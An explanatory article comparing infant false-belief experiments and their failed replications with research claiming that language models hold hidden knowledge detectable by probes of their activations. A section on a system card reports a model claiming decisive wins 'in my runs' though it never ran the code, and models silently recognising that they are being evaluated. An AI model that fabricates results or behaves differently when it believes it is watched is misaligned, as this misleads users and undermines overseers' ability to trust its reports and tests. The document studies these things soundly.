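# Infant false-belief replications and claims of hidden knowledge in language models

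## False-belief tasks and probes of language models

A false-belief task tests whether someone expects another agent to act on a belief that is no longer true. Psychologists have used such tasks since the early 1980s to study children's theory of mind, the everyday understanding that people have desires, beliefs and other mental states. For two decades, the results suggested that children begin to pass these tasks at about age four. From 2005 on, several laboratories measured where and how long infants looked, and reported that one- and two-year-olds already expect people to act on false beliefs. Many of those results later failed to replicate.

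Researchers who study large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now make a similar claim. They train a simple classifier on the numbers a model computes internally, and report that it can distinguish right answers from wrong ones even when the model answers incorrectly.

### The explicit task

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published the standard version of the false-belief task in 1983. In its best-known form, a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in the kitchen cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves the chocolate to a drawer. Maxi comes back, and the experimenter asks the child being tested where Maxi will look for it. The right answer is the cupboard, because Maxi did not see his mother move the chocolate. Psychologists call this an explicit task because the child has to answer a question, in words or by pointing.

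Wimmer and Perner tried two such stories on children aged three to nine. According to their abstract, reproduced in the *Theory of Mind* entry of the online catalogue PsychTable, none of the three-year-olds pointed to the right place in both stories, but 57% of the four- to six-year-olds and 86% of the six- to nine-year-olds did. Poor memory explains little of this, since the four- to six-year-olds who answered wrongly had forgotten the first hiding place in only about a fifth of cases.

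Hundreds of variations followed, and Wellman, Cross and Watson's *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* (2001) pooled 178 studies of them. Nearly all the tasks offered two possible answers, so a child who guessed would be right half the time. At 30 months, the youngest age with data, children were wrong more than 80% of the time. They reached 50% correct at 44 months and, on the fitted curve, about 75% a year later. Scores were reliably below chance up to 41 months and reliably above it from 48 months. The below-chance scores mean that young three-year-olds name the place where the chocolate really is rather than guessing. It made no difference whether Maxi was a doll, a drawing or a real person, or whether the experimenter asked where he would look or what he would think. Sodian, Kaltefleiter and Schuwerk (2024) describe steep progress between three and a half and six as the consistent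 finding of research since the 1980s.

### Looking time at 15 months

Onishi and Baillargeon (2005), in *Do 15-Month-Old Infants Understand False Beliefs?*, did not ask the infants a question. They used violation of expectation, a method that treats a longer look at an event as a sign that the infant did not expect it. "Looking-time is the gauge," Renée Baillargeon said in the University of Illinois' *Bright Babies* (2005).

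The method grew out of research on whether infants know that hidden objects still exist. Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon (2024) describe the first such experiment in *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm*. Infants of five and a half months watched a screen swing up and over like a drawbridge. The experimenters then put a box in its path. The infants looked longer when the screen swung all the way over, as if the box were not there, than when it stopped against the box. Infants with no expectation about the hidden box would have had less reason to look longer at the full swing. Because infants also look longer at things that are new or striking, Margoni and colleagues infer an expectation only when the experiment controls for other reasons like these.

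Each infant in the false-belief study saw five short trials. In the first, a toy slice of watermelon lay between a yellow box and a green box. A woman opened doors in the back wall, played with the toy, hid it in the green box and paused with her hand inside. In the second and third trials, she reached into the green box again, as if to get the toy.

The fourth trial gave the woman a true or a false belief about where the toy was. The toy or a box moved by itself, and she either watched through an opening in the back wall or could not see. Each infant saw one of four versions.

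| Version | What the woman saw | Where the toy was | Where she should think it was | Reach that should draw longer looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True belief, green | The yellow box slid partway over and back; the toy stayed put | Green | Green | Yellow |
| True belief, yellow | The toy moved from green to yellow | Yellow | Yellow | Green |
| False belief, green | Nothing; the toy moved from green to yellow behind the shut opening | Yellow | Green | Yellow |
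| False belief, yellow | The toy moved to yellow; after she shut the opening it went back to green | Green | Yellow | Green |

In the fifth trial, which was the test, the woman reached into one of the two boxes and paused, and the experimenters timed how long the infant went on looking. In the third row, the toy is in the yellow box, and the infant has seen it go there. An infant who expects people to search where things really are should look longer when the woman reaches into the green box, while one who expects her to act on her own belief should look longer when she reaches into the yellow box, even though the toy is inside.

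The sample was 56 infants, seven in each of eight groups (four versions, two possible reaches). Onishi and Baillargeon tested another 14 but excluded them, mostly for inattention or for looking times far from the rest of their group. In all four versions, the infants looked reliably longer when the woman reached into the box where she should not have believed the toy was. The test of that pattern gave F(1, 48) = 31.24, p < 0.0001. F compares the variation that the pattern accounts for with the variation among infants within the same group, and would be around 1 by chance alone. For the false-belief versions alone, the result was F(1, 24) = 16.69. The reported effect was large, though seven infants per group is very few.

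Together, the four versions rule out some simple explanations of the results. An infant who always expected the woman to search the toy's real location, or the box she had searched before, would have shown the wrong pattern in at least one version. Onishi and Baillargeon concluded that 15-month-olds already have a rudimentary, implicit understanding that people act on beliefs that may or may not match reality. They acknowledged that a rule such as "people search where they last saw a thing" would also fit the results, but preferred the belief account as more economical given their other findings.

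### Anticipatory looking at 25 months

A longer look shows at most that the infant did not expect what happened, and leaves open what the infant expected instead. In *Action Anticipation through Attribution of False Belief By Two-Year-Olds*, Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007) pointed out that an infant who thought the woman was merely ignorant might expect her to get it wrong, and so look longer when she got it right. They wanted to measure a definite prediction. Anticipatory looking allows this, because researchers treat a glance at a place before anything happens there as a prediction that something will.

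Their 25-month-olds sat on a parent's lap and watched films on a monitor with a built-in eye tracker. An actor sat behind a panel with two windows, and in front of each window stood a closed box. There were two familiarization trials:

- In the first, a bear puppet put a ball in the left-hand box while the actor watched. Both windows lit up, a chime sounded, and after a pause the actor reached through the left-hand window and took out the ball.
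- In the second, the puppet used the right-hand box, and the film stopped as the actor's hand touched it.

These trials taught the infants that the light and chime meant a window was about to open. The analysis excluded infants who did not look towards the right-hand window before it opened on the second trial, on the grounds that they had shown no inclination to predict.

One test trial followed, in one of two versions. In False Belief 1, the puppet put the ball in the left-hand box and then moved it to the right-hand box while the actor watched. The puppet went back to close the left-hand lid, and the actor turned her head to follow it. A telephone rang, the actor turned away, and the puppet took the ball out of the right-hand box and carried it off. The actor should therefore think the ball was in the right-hand box. In False Belief 2, the telephone rang as soon as the ball was in the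 left-hand box. The actor turned away, and the puppet moved the ball to the right-hand box, then took it out and carried it off. The actor should therefore think the ball was in the left-hand box. In both versions, the actor then turned back, the windows lit up, and the eye tracker recorded which window the infant looked at first.

Infants cannot succeed just by looking at where the ball is, because the ball has gone. They also cannot succeed in both versions by looking at where the ball was first or where it was last, because the ball started on the left and was last on the right in both versions, but the correct window differs. An infant who followed the actor's last point of attention would look at the wrong window in False Belief 1, where the closing of the lid had drawn the actor's attention to the left.

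Southgate and colleagues tested 36 infants and analysed data from 20, ten for each version. Of the 16 they excluded, eleven failed the filter, two looked away at the crucial moment, two looked at neither window, and the eye tracker could not be calibrated for one. Of the 20 analysed, 17 looked first at the window that matched the actor's false belief, nine of ten in False Belief 1 and eight of ten in False Belief 2. Guessing would produce a split this uneven about three times in a thousand. The infants also looked longer at the correct window, for an average of 956 milliseconds compared with 496 for the other.

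Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021) report in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* that 20 of 31 infants (65%) in the original study passed the filter on the second familiarization trial. With two windows, guessing would give about half, so the evidence that infants were predicting at all was modest, even on a trial that involved no false belief. Kampis and colleagues, who included two of the original authors, also corrected the reported time from the cue to the opening of the window from 1,750 to 2,750 milliseconds.

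### Activations and probes

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes scores for what the next token might be. It turns each token into a long list of numbers, then passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer recalculates every list using the tokens that came before. The numbers computed along the way are called activations, and the list for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. Users never see the activations, but a researcher with a copy of the model can record all of them.

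A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some property, such as truth, from these activations. *LUMOS* (2026), a study that traces facts from a model's training data to its answers, gives a plain recipe. The researchers pair each question with one correct answer, labelled 1, and one incorrect answer, labelled 0, which they take from the model's own mistakes where it has made any. They run each question and answer through the model and record the hidden state of the last token at every layer. For each layer they then fit a logistic regression, a formula that turns a list of numbers into a probability:

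p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The expression w·h is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. Training adjusts w and b until p is high for correct answers and low for incorrect ones, and does not change the language model. The researchers use one set of questions to choose the layer where the probe performs best, then score the probe on another set.

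*A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) uses an even simpler probe, whose weights are the average activations from a model's successful attempts at a problem minus the average from its failed ones. An attempt scores high if its activations lie far along the direction given by these weights.

Testing a probe on new material is essential because a hidden state can contain a thousand numbers or more, and a probe with that many weights can fit its training examples by chance. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) used logical arguments with 30 different structures. They trained the probe on 29 structures, tested it on the thirtieth, and repeated this until they had tested it on every structure. This strict test guards against memorised examples, but a probe may still respond to something other than truth, such as superficial resemblance between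 statements, a concern raised in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025).

### The logit margin and AUC

From the hidden state at the last layer the model computes one score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and a higher logit means a more probable token. When a question calls for YES or NO, two of them matter, and the difference between them is the logit margin:

m = logit(YES) − logit(NO)

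If the model has to pick the higher-scoring of the two tokens, it answers YES when m is above zero and NO when m is below. The margin contains more information than the answer, because margins of 0.1 and 8 both produce YES.

Villuri and colleagues point out that m is a weighted sum of the activations at the last layer. It works rather like a probe, but the model's own training sets its weights and it needs no labelled examples. YES's share of the two answers' combined probability is 1 / (1 + e^−m), the same curve that a logistic-regression probe uses.

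Most researchers compare a probe with a margin using AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that a measure scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Suppose a model judges six conclusions and answers YES when its margin is above zero. The three valid conclusions have margins of 5.0, 4.1 and 3.0, and the three invalid ones have margins of 3.6, 2.2 and 1.9. The model therefore answers YES every time and gets half of them right, the same as chance. Pairing each valid conclusion with each invalid one gives nine pairs. The valid conclusion has the higher margin in every pair except 3.0 against 3.6, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Raising the cut-off for YES from zero to 2.6 would leave the AUC unchanged, but the model would then get five of the six right.

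Villuri and colleagues found a very similar pattern in Qwen3-0.6B, a small model with 0.6 billion parameters. In 1,200 trials, the model had to say whether a conclusion followed from some premises. Half the conclusions were valid, and the other half differed from a valid one by a single change of meaning, such as an added "not". The model answered YES every time. Its logit margin still separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.89, and a probe of its activations reached 0.96. The margins tended to be higher for valid conclusions, but all of them were well above zero, so the model never answered NO. A new cut-off, fitted on other structures, raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

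Whether any of this is hidden knowledge depends on what counts as the model's output. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) pairs correct answers to a question with incorrect ones and measures knowledge as the share of pairs in which a scoring method ranks the correct answer higher. This is close to an AUC computed within a single question. External scoring methods can use only the model's token probabilities, while internal methods can also use its activations. Under the paper's definition, a model has hidden knowledge if some internal method ranks answers better than every external method, by more than chance variation would explain.

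The study tested three openly available models on about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a certain book or whom a certain person married. A linear probe ranked the answers better than the best external method for every model. The average relative gap was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma, a wide range for three models of similar size. The definition of hidden knowledge is also demanding, because it counts a logit margin as external. For the model that always answered YES, only the step from 0.89 to 0.96 could qualify as hidden, since the rest was available to anyone who could see the model's answer probabilities.

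### A silent measure against an answer

In both lines of research, a measure other than the subject's answers appears to show something that the answers do not. Young three-year-olds say that Maxi will look in the drawer, yet infants half their age seem to expect a person to search where she last saw her toy. A language model answers YES to everything, yet its activations separate valid conclusions from invalid ones. In each case, the researcher infers from the measure what the child or the model knows. This is an analogy between methods, which none of these experimenters set out to test.

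The analogy is imperfect in one respect, because infants cannot yet answer the false-belief question in words. Researchers measure where they look instead, and the wrong verbal answers on record come from older children. A language model can answer in words, and its answer and the probe's score come from the same system on the same trial. Researchers can therefore compare the two item by item, which they cannot do with a 15-month-old. A claim that the model has hidden knowledge also has to hold up against the answer the model gave and explain why that answer was wrong.

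## Hidden competence and the argument for it

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the speaker's use of it on a given occasion. People lose track of long sentences and forget words they know, so a mistake is weak evidence of ignorance. Gekhman and colleagues draw on this distinction, and on the experience of having a word on the tip of one's tongue, when they ask whether language models know more than they express. Psychologists who credit infants with an understanding of false beliefs also need the distinction. On their view, a three-year-old who says that Maxi will look in the drawer has that understanding but fails to use it when answering, which is a failure of performance.

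The distinction allows for hidden competence without showing that anyone has it. A pupil who fails an exam may have known the material and panicked, or may not have known it. Telling these cases apart takes an argument, which researchers in both fields seldom write out in full. Reconstructed to fit infants and language models alike, it has five premises:

1. The silent measure picks up a real signal, and other researchers can repeat the result.
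2. The signal tracks the content in question, such as where someone believes a toy to be or whether an answer is true, and not something else that varies with it.
3. Other measures of the same content agree.
4. The answers fail because of limits on performance, and not because the competence is missing.
5. The state behind the signal deserves the name of belief or knowledge.

If all five hold, the infant or the model believes or knows something that its answers do not show.

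### What each premise rules out

A signal needs explaining only if it is real. Samples as small as those in the first infant studies can produce a striking pattern by chance, especially if the researchers have some freedom over which infants to exclude. A language model produces practically the same activations each time it is given the same text, so repeating a measurement on that text is trivial. However, the probe's success may not repeat on new questions, on another model, or when the probe is trained on other examples.

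A real signal can also reflect something other than the competence being tested. Infants look longer at whatever is new or striking, and true sentences differ from false ones in other ways, such as how often people write them. An infant experiment might therefore measure attention to novelty, and a probe of a language model might detect familiar wording. Infant researchers are looking for a general ability, the understanding that people act on their beliefs, and each trial samples it. Claims about language models can instead concern one fact at a time, so a model might have hidden knowledge of who made a certain bus but not of who wrote a certain book.

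When different measures agree, the result is less likely to be a quirk of one method. Two studies, one using looking time and the other anticipatory looking, seemed to find the same understanding in infants, but they tested different children at different ages, so neither could show whether an infant who passed one test would pass the other. Researchers had trained truth probes on language models for some years before *Inside-Out*, and the probes did not always agree with the models' direct answers. A real competence might show up on only one measure, but a researcher could not then distinguish it from a quirk of that measure. Claims of hidden competence are even harder to support because they start from a disagreement between the silent measure and the answer, so support has to come from other silent measures or from behaviour that does not depend on the answer.

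Wrong answers are also evidence, and the premise about performance has to account for them. A defender of hidden competence should be able to name the obstacle that prevented a correct answer. The model that answered YES to every question from Villuri and colleagues had a badly placed cut-off, and moving it corrected many of the answers. Young three-year-olds' errors are harder to explain. Difficulty alone would make them guess, but they score below chance, so the obstacle must also push them towards the object's real location. If no such obstacle exists, a wrong answer most naturally means that the child or the model does not know.

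The last premise concerns whether to call the state knowledge. Tree rings carry information about past rainfall that a trained observer can read, but nobody thinks the tree knows how much it rained. Activations might carry information about truth in the same way, with the probe in the observer's place. If a claim of hidden knowledge fails only at this premise, the activations still distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but it doesn't follow that the model knows which are right.

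### Knowledge as ranking

Gekhman and colleagues give the most exact version of the argument for language models. Researchers usually test whether a model knows a fact by asking it a question and marking the reply, but Gekhman and colleagues find this unreliable. The reply can change with the wording of the question and the method used to pick each token. A model that picks tokens one at a time can produce a wrong answer even when it gives a right one a higher overall probability. A single correct reply also does not establish full knowledge, since a model that knows where the Empire State Building is should accept both "NYC" and "New York City".

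Their own measure, the share of answer pairs ranked the right way, therefore covers all the plausible answers. They call it K, and it is always relative to a scoring function, a procedure that uses the model to turn a question and a proposed answer into a number:

K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

A K of 1 counts as perfect knowledge. Strictly, K is an average over all ways of wording the question, but the study used one wording for each, to save computation. The same model can have a K of 0.2 for a fact by one scoring function and 0.9 by another, and the definition of hidden knowledge uses this. With K averaged over a set of facts, the model has hidden knowledge of them if, for some internal function (one that may use activations),

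K(internal) > highest K(external) + Δ

where Δ is a margin large enough to exclude chance differences. A probe used as the internal function must not have seen the tested facts in its own training. Otherwise a high K might show what the probe had learned from the researchers and not what the model knew.

### The maker of the Volvo B58

One of the study's own questions shows how this works: "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus, and the reference answer is Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The researchers scored candidate answers from the model Gemma 2 in four ways. The first three are external:

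- *Generation probability* is the chance that the model produces exactly this answer, found by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens.
- *Length-adjusted probability* is the geometric mean of those token probabilities, so that long answers do not lose out merely for being long.
- *P(True)* comes from showing the model the proposed answer and asking whether it is correct. The score is the probability of the reply that stands for "correct".
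- The *probe* is the internal function.

| Answer | Generation probability | Length-adjusted probability | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | 0.041 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | **0/4** | **0/4** | **3/4** | **4/4** |

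One right answer and four wrong ones make four pairs. By generation probability, Volvo Buses comes last and wins none of them. P(True) puts it above BMW, BMW engines and Stellantis but level with BMW Group, and a tie does not count as a win, so K is 0.75. The probe puts it above all four. On this question, then, the internal K exceeds the best external K by 0.25. (The model also produced the shorter answer "Volvo", which the researchers accepted as right. Including it makes eight pairs, and the four values of K become 3/8, 2/8, 5/8 and 8/8.)

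The probe gives the right answer, Volvo Buses, a score of only 0.465. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, it would classify every answer in the table as wrong, including this one. K depends only on the order of the scores, so a model can have "perfect knowledge" in this sense even if its internal signal marks no answer as correct.

### Three models and 1,700 questions

The three models were the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 (8 billion parameters), Mistral (7 billion) and Gemma 2 (9 billion). The questions concerned four kinds of fact: whom a person married, who wrote a work, which company makes a product and which label represents a musician. The researchers chose these because such questions have a single clear answer that is hard to guess. Capital cities would be easier to guess because there are only about 200 of them, far fewer than the people someone might have married.

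For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers from the model. For 64% of the questions, the sample did not include the reference answer, so they added it by hand. A different language model, Qwen2.5 14B, marked every answer as right or wrong. The researchers checked 1,080 of these verdicts and estimated that over 99% were correct. That figure slightly overstates the marker's accuracy, because wrong answers outnumbered right ones by about 60 to one. Of the answers it marked as right, between 91% and 100% were right, depending on the kind of fact.

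Taking the wrong answers from the model's own output ensures that they are plausible. It also biases the test against generation probability, because a right answer that never appeared in 1,000 attempts will usually score below the wrong answers that did. This bias is not built into P(True), which was the best external function in every comparison.

To make the probe track truth and not something close to it, the researchers trained it on 2,000 separate questions that the model had answered correctly, each with the correct answer and one wrong answer drawn from the same model. If they had invented implausible wrong answers, the probe might have learned to recognise answers the model assigns high probability. If they had collected whatever the model answered, most of the right answers would have come from questions it could answer reliably and most of the wrong ones from questions it could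 not. The probe might then have learned to tell those two kinds of question apart, which does not help in choosing between two answers to the same question. Comparing answers to a single question also helps, since general uncertainty about the question would affect all of them.

The probe's average K was higher than the best external function's in all 12 combinations of model and kind of fact, and every difference was statistically significant. The average gap of 40% is relative, so if the best external function ranked 50% of the pairs correctly, a gap of that size would mean the probe ranked 70% correctly. This is solid evidence of a real signal, though it comes from one team and one type of probe.

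Llama had the smallest gap of the three models because P(True) works well on it. The gap would have been considerably larger if measured against either of the other two external functions. How much knowledge a model appears to hide therefore depends heavily on how thoroughly researchers have tested for that knowledge with external functions.

### Every external function

Under the definition, one internal function is enough to demonstrate hidden knowledge, and the researchers use this to defend relying on a single probe. But that function has to outperform every external one, and nobody can test them all. The study compared the probe with three external functions. The researchers also tried asking the models to state their confidence as a number, on several scales, but dropped this because it worked poorly.

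Adding another external function to the comparison can raise the best external K but never lower it, so for this probe the reported gap is an upper limit on the gap the definition calls for. P(True) used only one wording of its question, and other wordings might do better. The probe was also trained on 2,000 labelled questions, while the external functions were not trained. A fairer comparison would use an external function that combines all three external scores, with weights fitted to the same labelled examples.

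Taken literally, the definition might leave little that counts as hidden. A model computes its logits as weighted sums of the activations at the last layer, and it has tens of thousands of tokens in its vocabulary but only a few thousand activations. Someone with the full list of token probabilities could therefore, in most cases, recover those activations and run a probe on them. This would count as external because it uses only token probabilities. Only information that is in earlier layers but lost by the last one would stay hidden. In practice, "external" means the simple scores that somebody has thought to compute. One of these, the logit margin, already showed most of the separation in the model that Villuri and colleagues studied.

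This matters most for the premise about performance. The obstacle lies in how the researchers asked if a better question would bring the knowledge out, but deeper in the model if no external function could recover it. The 40% figure does not show which is the case.

### Answers the models never gave

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. The study's most surprising result is that, for 9% of the questions, the probe ranked a true answer the models never produced above every wrong one. The researchers had added these true answers by hand. The share falls to 7.2% if the true answer must also have a generation probability below 1%.

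Luck is unlikely to explain most of these cases. The marriage questions average more than 200 different marked answers each, so a random ranking would rarely put the true one first. A probe that had only learned which answers the model assigns high probability would also fail here, because the model assigns these true answers very low probability.

The probe's training leaves room for another explanation. Each right answer in its training set matched the reference database's entry, while the wrong answers came from sampling at a high temperature, which makes a model's output more erratic. The probe may therefore have learned partly to prefer tidy, standard names. The answer the researchers inserted by hand was such a name, taken from the same database, so it could have had an advantage unrelated to its truth. Inserting a false name from the database in the same way would test this, but the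 researchers do not report doing so.

The researchers also used the probe to choose answers. When the three models took the most probable token at each step, they answered 21.2% of the questions correctly on average. Choosing the probe's top-ranked answer from 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%, and to 32.0% when the true answer was always among the candidates. The signal is therefore useful to someone who has the probe, but it is limited, since the probe still ranked a wrong answer highest for about two-thirds of the questions when the true answer was available.

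The definition settles by stipulation whether any of this counts as knowledge in the everyday sense. The researchers acknowledge that K takes no account of related facts, although someone who knows that Paris is the capital of France would also be expected to know that Paris is in France.

### Facts the model had met in training

Any claim that a model knows something and fails to express it is stronger if the model had a chance to learn it. Gekhman and colleagues could not check this because the companies behind Llama, Mistral and Gemma have not published their full training data. *LUMOS* could, because it used OLMo 2, a family of models whose training text is public. It searched the text for the people, places and concepts in its questions, and classed those that appeared exactly once as rare.

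On these rare facts, a probe separated right answers from wrong ones with 84% accuracy, while the model's own answers were correct 54% of the time. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the probe classifies one answer at a time as right or wrong while the model picks from several options, so guessing would give them different scores. But the training record shows that the model was trained on the relevant text, so its wrong answers can't be explained by a lack of exposure to it.

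The gap narrowed in larger models. Across all the facts from the training text, rare and common, the 32-billion-parameter version answered 83% of the academic questions and 80% of the general ones correctly, while the linear probe scored 71% and 78%. Here the model's answers were at least as good a guide to its knowledge as its activations were. *Inside-Out* tested models with seven to nine billion parameters because its method takes too much computation to run on larger ones, so its 40% figure may not apply to the much larger systems that most people now use.

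### Unspoken beliefs in a system card

AI companies already reason this way about the models they release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model with different safeguards, reports the company's pre-release tests. One part uses the model's activations to look for motives and beliefs that it did not put into words.

The tool for this is a natural language autoencoder, which takes the activations at one token and describes them in English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, present it as unsupervised, meaning it learns without labelled examples. This makes it far more flexible than a probe, which can detect only the property its trainers chose, but its output is harder to check because there is usually no label to compare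 a description with. Anthropic's introduction for general readers, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), describes activations as encoding "Claude's thoughts", which presupposes the last premise of the argument.

For the system card, Anthropic had another Claude model use the tool to examine transcripts that the company's monitoring had flagged as concerning, most of them from an early version of the model under study. Claude looked for places where the decoded descriptions differed from what the model had written or went beyond it. It then sorted the findings into patterns, and people reviewed them. In one pattern, the model "thinks it is being evaluated, never says so, and behaves well anyway". In another, it makes something up and internally knows that it has done so. Anthropic did not regard any of the patterns as a sign of serious misalignment.

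The company describes in detail one case in which the model invented results. In a chat where it could not run code, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and offered two strategies. It wrote in its notes that the second one won decisively "in my runs", though there had been no runs. The description decoded at those words was that the model "never actually ran it in the session".

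This is a better case than most because the transcript independently confirms that the description was accurate. It doesn't establish whether the model knew, as it wrote the sentence, that the claim was false. The model's activations might have contained only separate pieces of information, such as a chat without tools and a claim about test results, and the autoencoder might have combined them to infer that the claim was false.

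The other detailed case is a long simulated conversation with a user who had become very dependent on the model. The model handled it well, declining to make major life decisions for the user and pointing them towards a therapist and the people in their life. Nothing in the conversation mentioned testing, but at several points the decoded descriptions referred to it as a graded exercise. Much later, the model's visible reasoning included a brief suggestion that the scenario might be a role-play or a test, so a second measure gives the decoded descriptions some support. But the conversation was artificial, and the activations might reflect the style of machine-written text even if the model hadn't concluded that it was being evaluated.

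The investigator was looking for discrepancies in transcripts already flagged as concerning, so these examples cannot show how common such states are. A later system card, for Claude Mythos 5.2, gives rates. cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), a LessWrong post, reports that a judge model scored each transcript from the company's behavioural tests on a scale of 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the decoded descriptions connect an awareness of being tested to a concrete choice the model made. The share of transcripts scoring 6 or more was 43% for Mythos 5.2, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

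The post's main criticism is that the company gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of this awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. The scores cannot be used to estimate this effect, because they come from a judge's reading of descriptions and not from an experiment. A more direct test would be to suppress the state and observe what the model does. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, already included a section on inhibiting internal representations of evaluation awareness.

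## Replicability of the infant studies

The first premise of the argument for hidden competence is that the silent measure detects a real signal that other researchers can replicate. For about a decade, hardly anyone checked this for infants. In *How (not) to measure infant Theory of Mind* (2018), Dörrenberg, Rakoczy and Liszkowski pointed out that most of the published infant studies had small samples and a single test trial per child. Most had no published replication by an independent laboratory.

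Several teams then published replications around the same time. Some were direct replications, which keep the original materials and procedure as far as possible, and others were conceptual replications, which test the same idea with a new set-up. A failed direct replication is stronger evidence against the original finding than a failed conceptual one, because fewer differences between the two studies could explain the failure.

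Most of these teams also preregistered their studies, publicly recording their sample size, exclusion rules and analysis before collecting data. This left them little freedom to choose which infants to exclude after seeing the results. Several teams followed methodologist Uri Simonsohn's rule of thumb that a replication should have about 2.5 times as many participants as the original.

### Anticipatory looking in adults

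Some of the most systematic replications tested adults, even though adults pass explicit false-belief tasks easily. Earlier studies had reported that when adults watch the same films shown to infants, their glances follow other people's beliefs. Many theorists concluded that a single automatic ability appears in infancy and lasts for life. If so, it should show up in adults, who are much easier to test.

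*Is Implicit Theory of Mind a Real and Robust Phenomenon?* (Kulke, 2018) reports a preregistered replication of four anticipatory-looking tasks, using films the original researchers supplied. In each film, a character wants an object, and the object moves while the character is not watching. An eye tracker records where the viewer looks just before the character goes to search. The team tested 119 adults on all four tasks in random order. Only 43 met the original inclusion criteria for every task, so the number analysed varies by task.

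The main measure for two of the tasks was a difference score, which is the time spent looking at the correct side minus the time spent looking at the wrong side, divided by the sum of the two. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no preference.

- **Low and Watts (2013).** The original participants, children and adults, looked mostly at the place where the character believed the object to be. Kulke's 119 adults did the same, with an average difference score of 0.35 (p < 0.001).
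- **Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007).** This is the task with two windows and a puppet, which Senju and colleagues also gave to adults in 2009. The average score was 0.16, which is not reliably different from zero (p = 0.083), and the two versions of the task gave opposite results.
- **Surian and Geraci (2012).** An animated triangle looks for a ball. In the original study, infants' first looks went to the ball's real location when the triangle knew where it was, and to the other location when it did not. The adults managed only the first half. When the triangle had a false belief, 50 still looked first at the ball's real location and 33 at the correct one.
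- **Schneider and colleagues (2012).** A woman has a true or a false belief about which box contains a ball, and viewers click a mouse whenever she waves. The original adults looked longer at the empty box when she wrongly believed the ball was there. In the replication, they spent about 7% of the measured time on the empty box whatever she believed.

Only the first of these four results replicated in full. The team counts the last one as a partial replication because viewers looked slightly less at the ball's real location when the woman had a false belief (11% of the time against 13%). The p-value for this difference is below 0.001, but it may overstate the evidence, because the reported degrees of freedom (431 for 108 people) imply that the analysis treated each person's four trials as if they came from four people.

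Four tasks in one session might have tired the participants or made them suspicious, so the team gave the Schneider task on its own to 91 new adults and analysed data from 82 of them. The result was the same, with participants looking at the empty box 6% of the time in both conditions. The only effect that had replicated, in the Low and Watts task, disappeared when the team removed two visual cues from the films.

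A second team had more success with the two-window task. Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018, *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*) filmed their own version, copying the original as closely as they could, and showed it to 115 adults. Of the 54 who met the inclusion criteria, 36 looked first at the window that matched the actor's false belief (p = 0.020). They also looked at it for longer, averaging 393 milliseconds against 240 for the other window.

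This is a modest success. The analysis excluded more than half of the adults, 29 of them because they had not looked at the correct window during familiarization. When the team included everyone who had looked at either window in the test, 46 of 75 were correct (p = 0.064). The result also conflicts with Kulke's. Schuwerk and colleagues used only False Belief 2, and in that version Kulke's adults had tended to look at the wrong window.

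Studies of adults test a claim about infants only indirectly. The films are simple and slow, so adults may have little reason to anticipate anything in them. Kulke's team acknowledges this limitation and calls for tests of other age groups.

### Anticipatory looking in toddlers

Clements and Perner's 1994 study was the first to find children looking at one place but naming another. As Schuwerk and colleagues describe it, the children heard a story about a mouse called Sam, who wrongly thinks his cheese is still in box A. When told that Sam was about to come out and look for the cheese, most young three-year-olds looked at the exit by box A, but when asked where he would come out, they named the exit by box B. Children under three did not show this looking pattern.

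Southgate and colleagues found the effect at 25 months, about a year earlier than previous work had. This may be because their puppet took the ball away, so the ball's real location could not draw the child's gaze. Schuwerk and colleagues, including Perner, set out to test this explanation by comparing films in which the ball disappeared with films in which it stayed, but they first had to reproduce the original effect.

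Forty-eight children aged between about 21 and 41 months watched the films in day-care centres in Salzburg. The original filter, which requires a correct look on the second familiarization trial, removed 27 children, 17 of whom had looked at the wrong window. Of the 20 children remaining in the analysis, seven looked first at the correct window in the false-belief test, compared with the ten expected from guessing.

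Each child had seen three sets of films, so the team could also pick out the children who seemed to follow the action best. Six had looked at the correct window in the second familiarization trial of every set. Only one of the six did so in the false-belief test.

The team then ran a preregistered experiment solely to replicate the original study, testing 78 children of the same age, 25 months. The filter removed 51 of them, and other exclusions left 17. Six of the 17 looked first at the correct window. The group looked longer at the wrong window than at the correct one, 721 milliseconds against 255 (p = 0.020).

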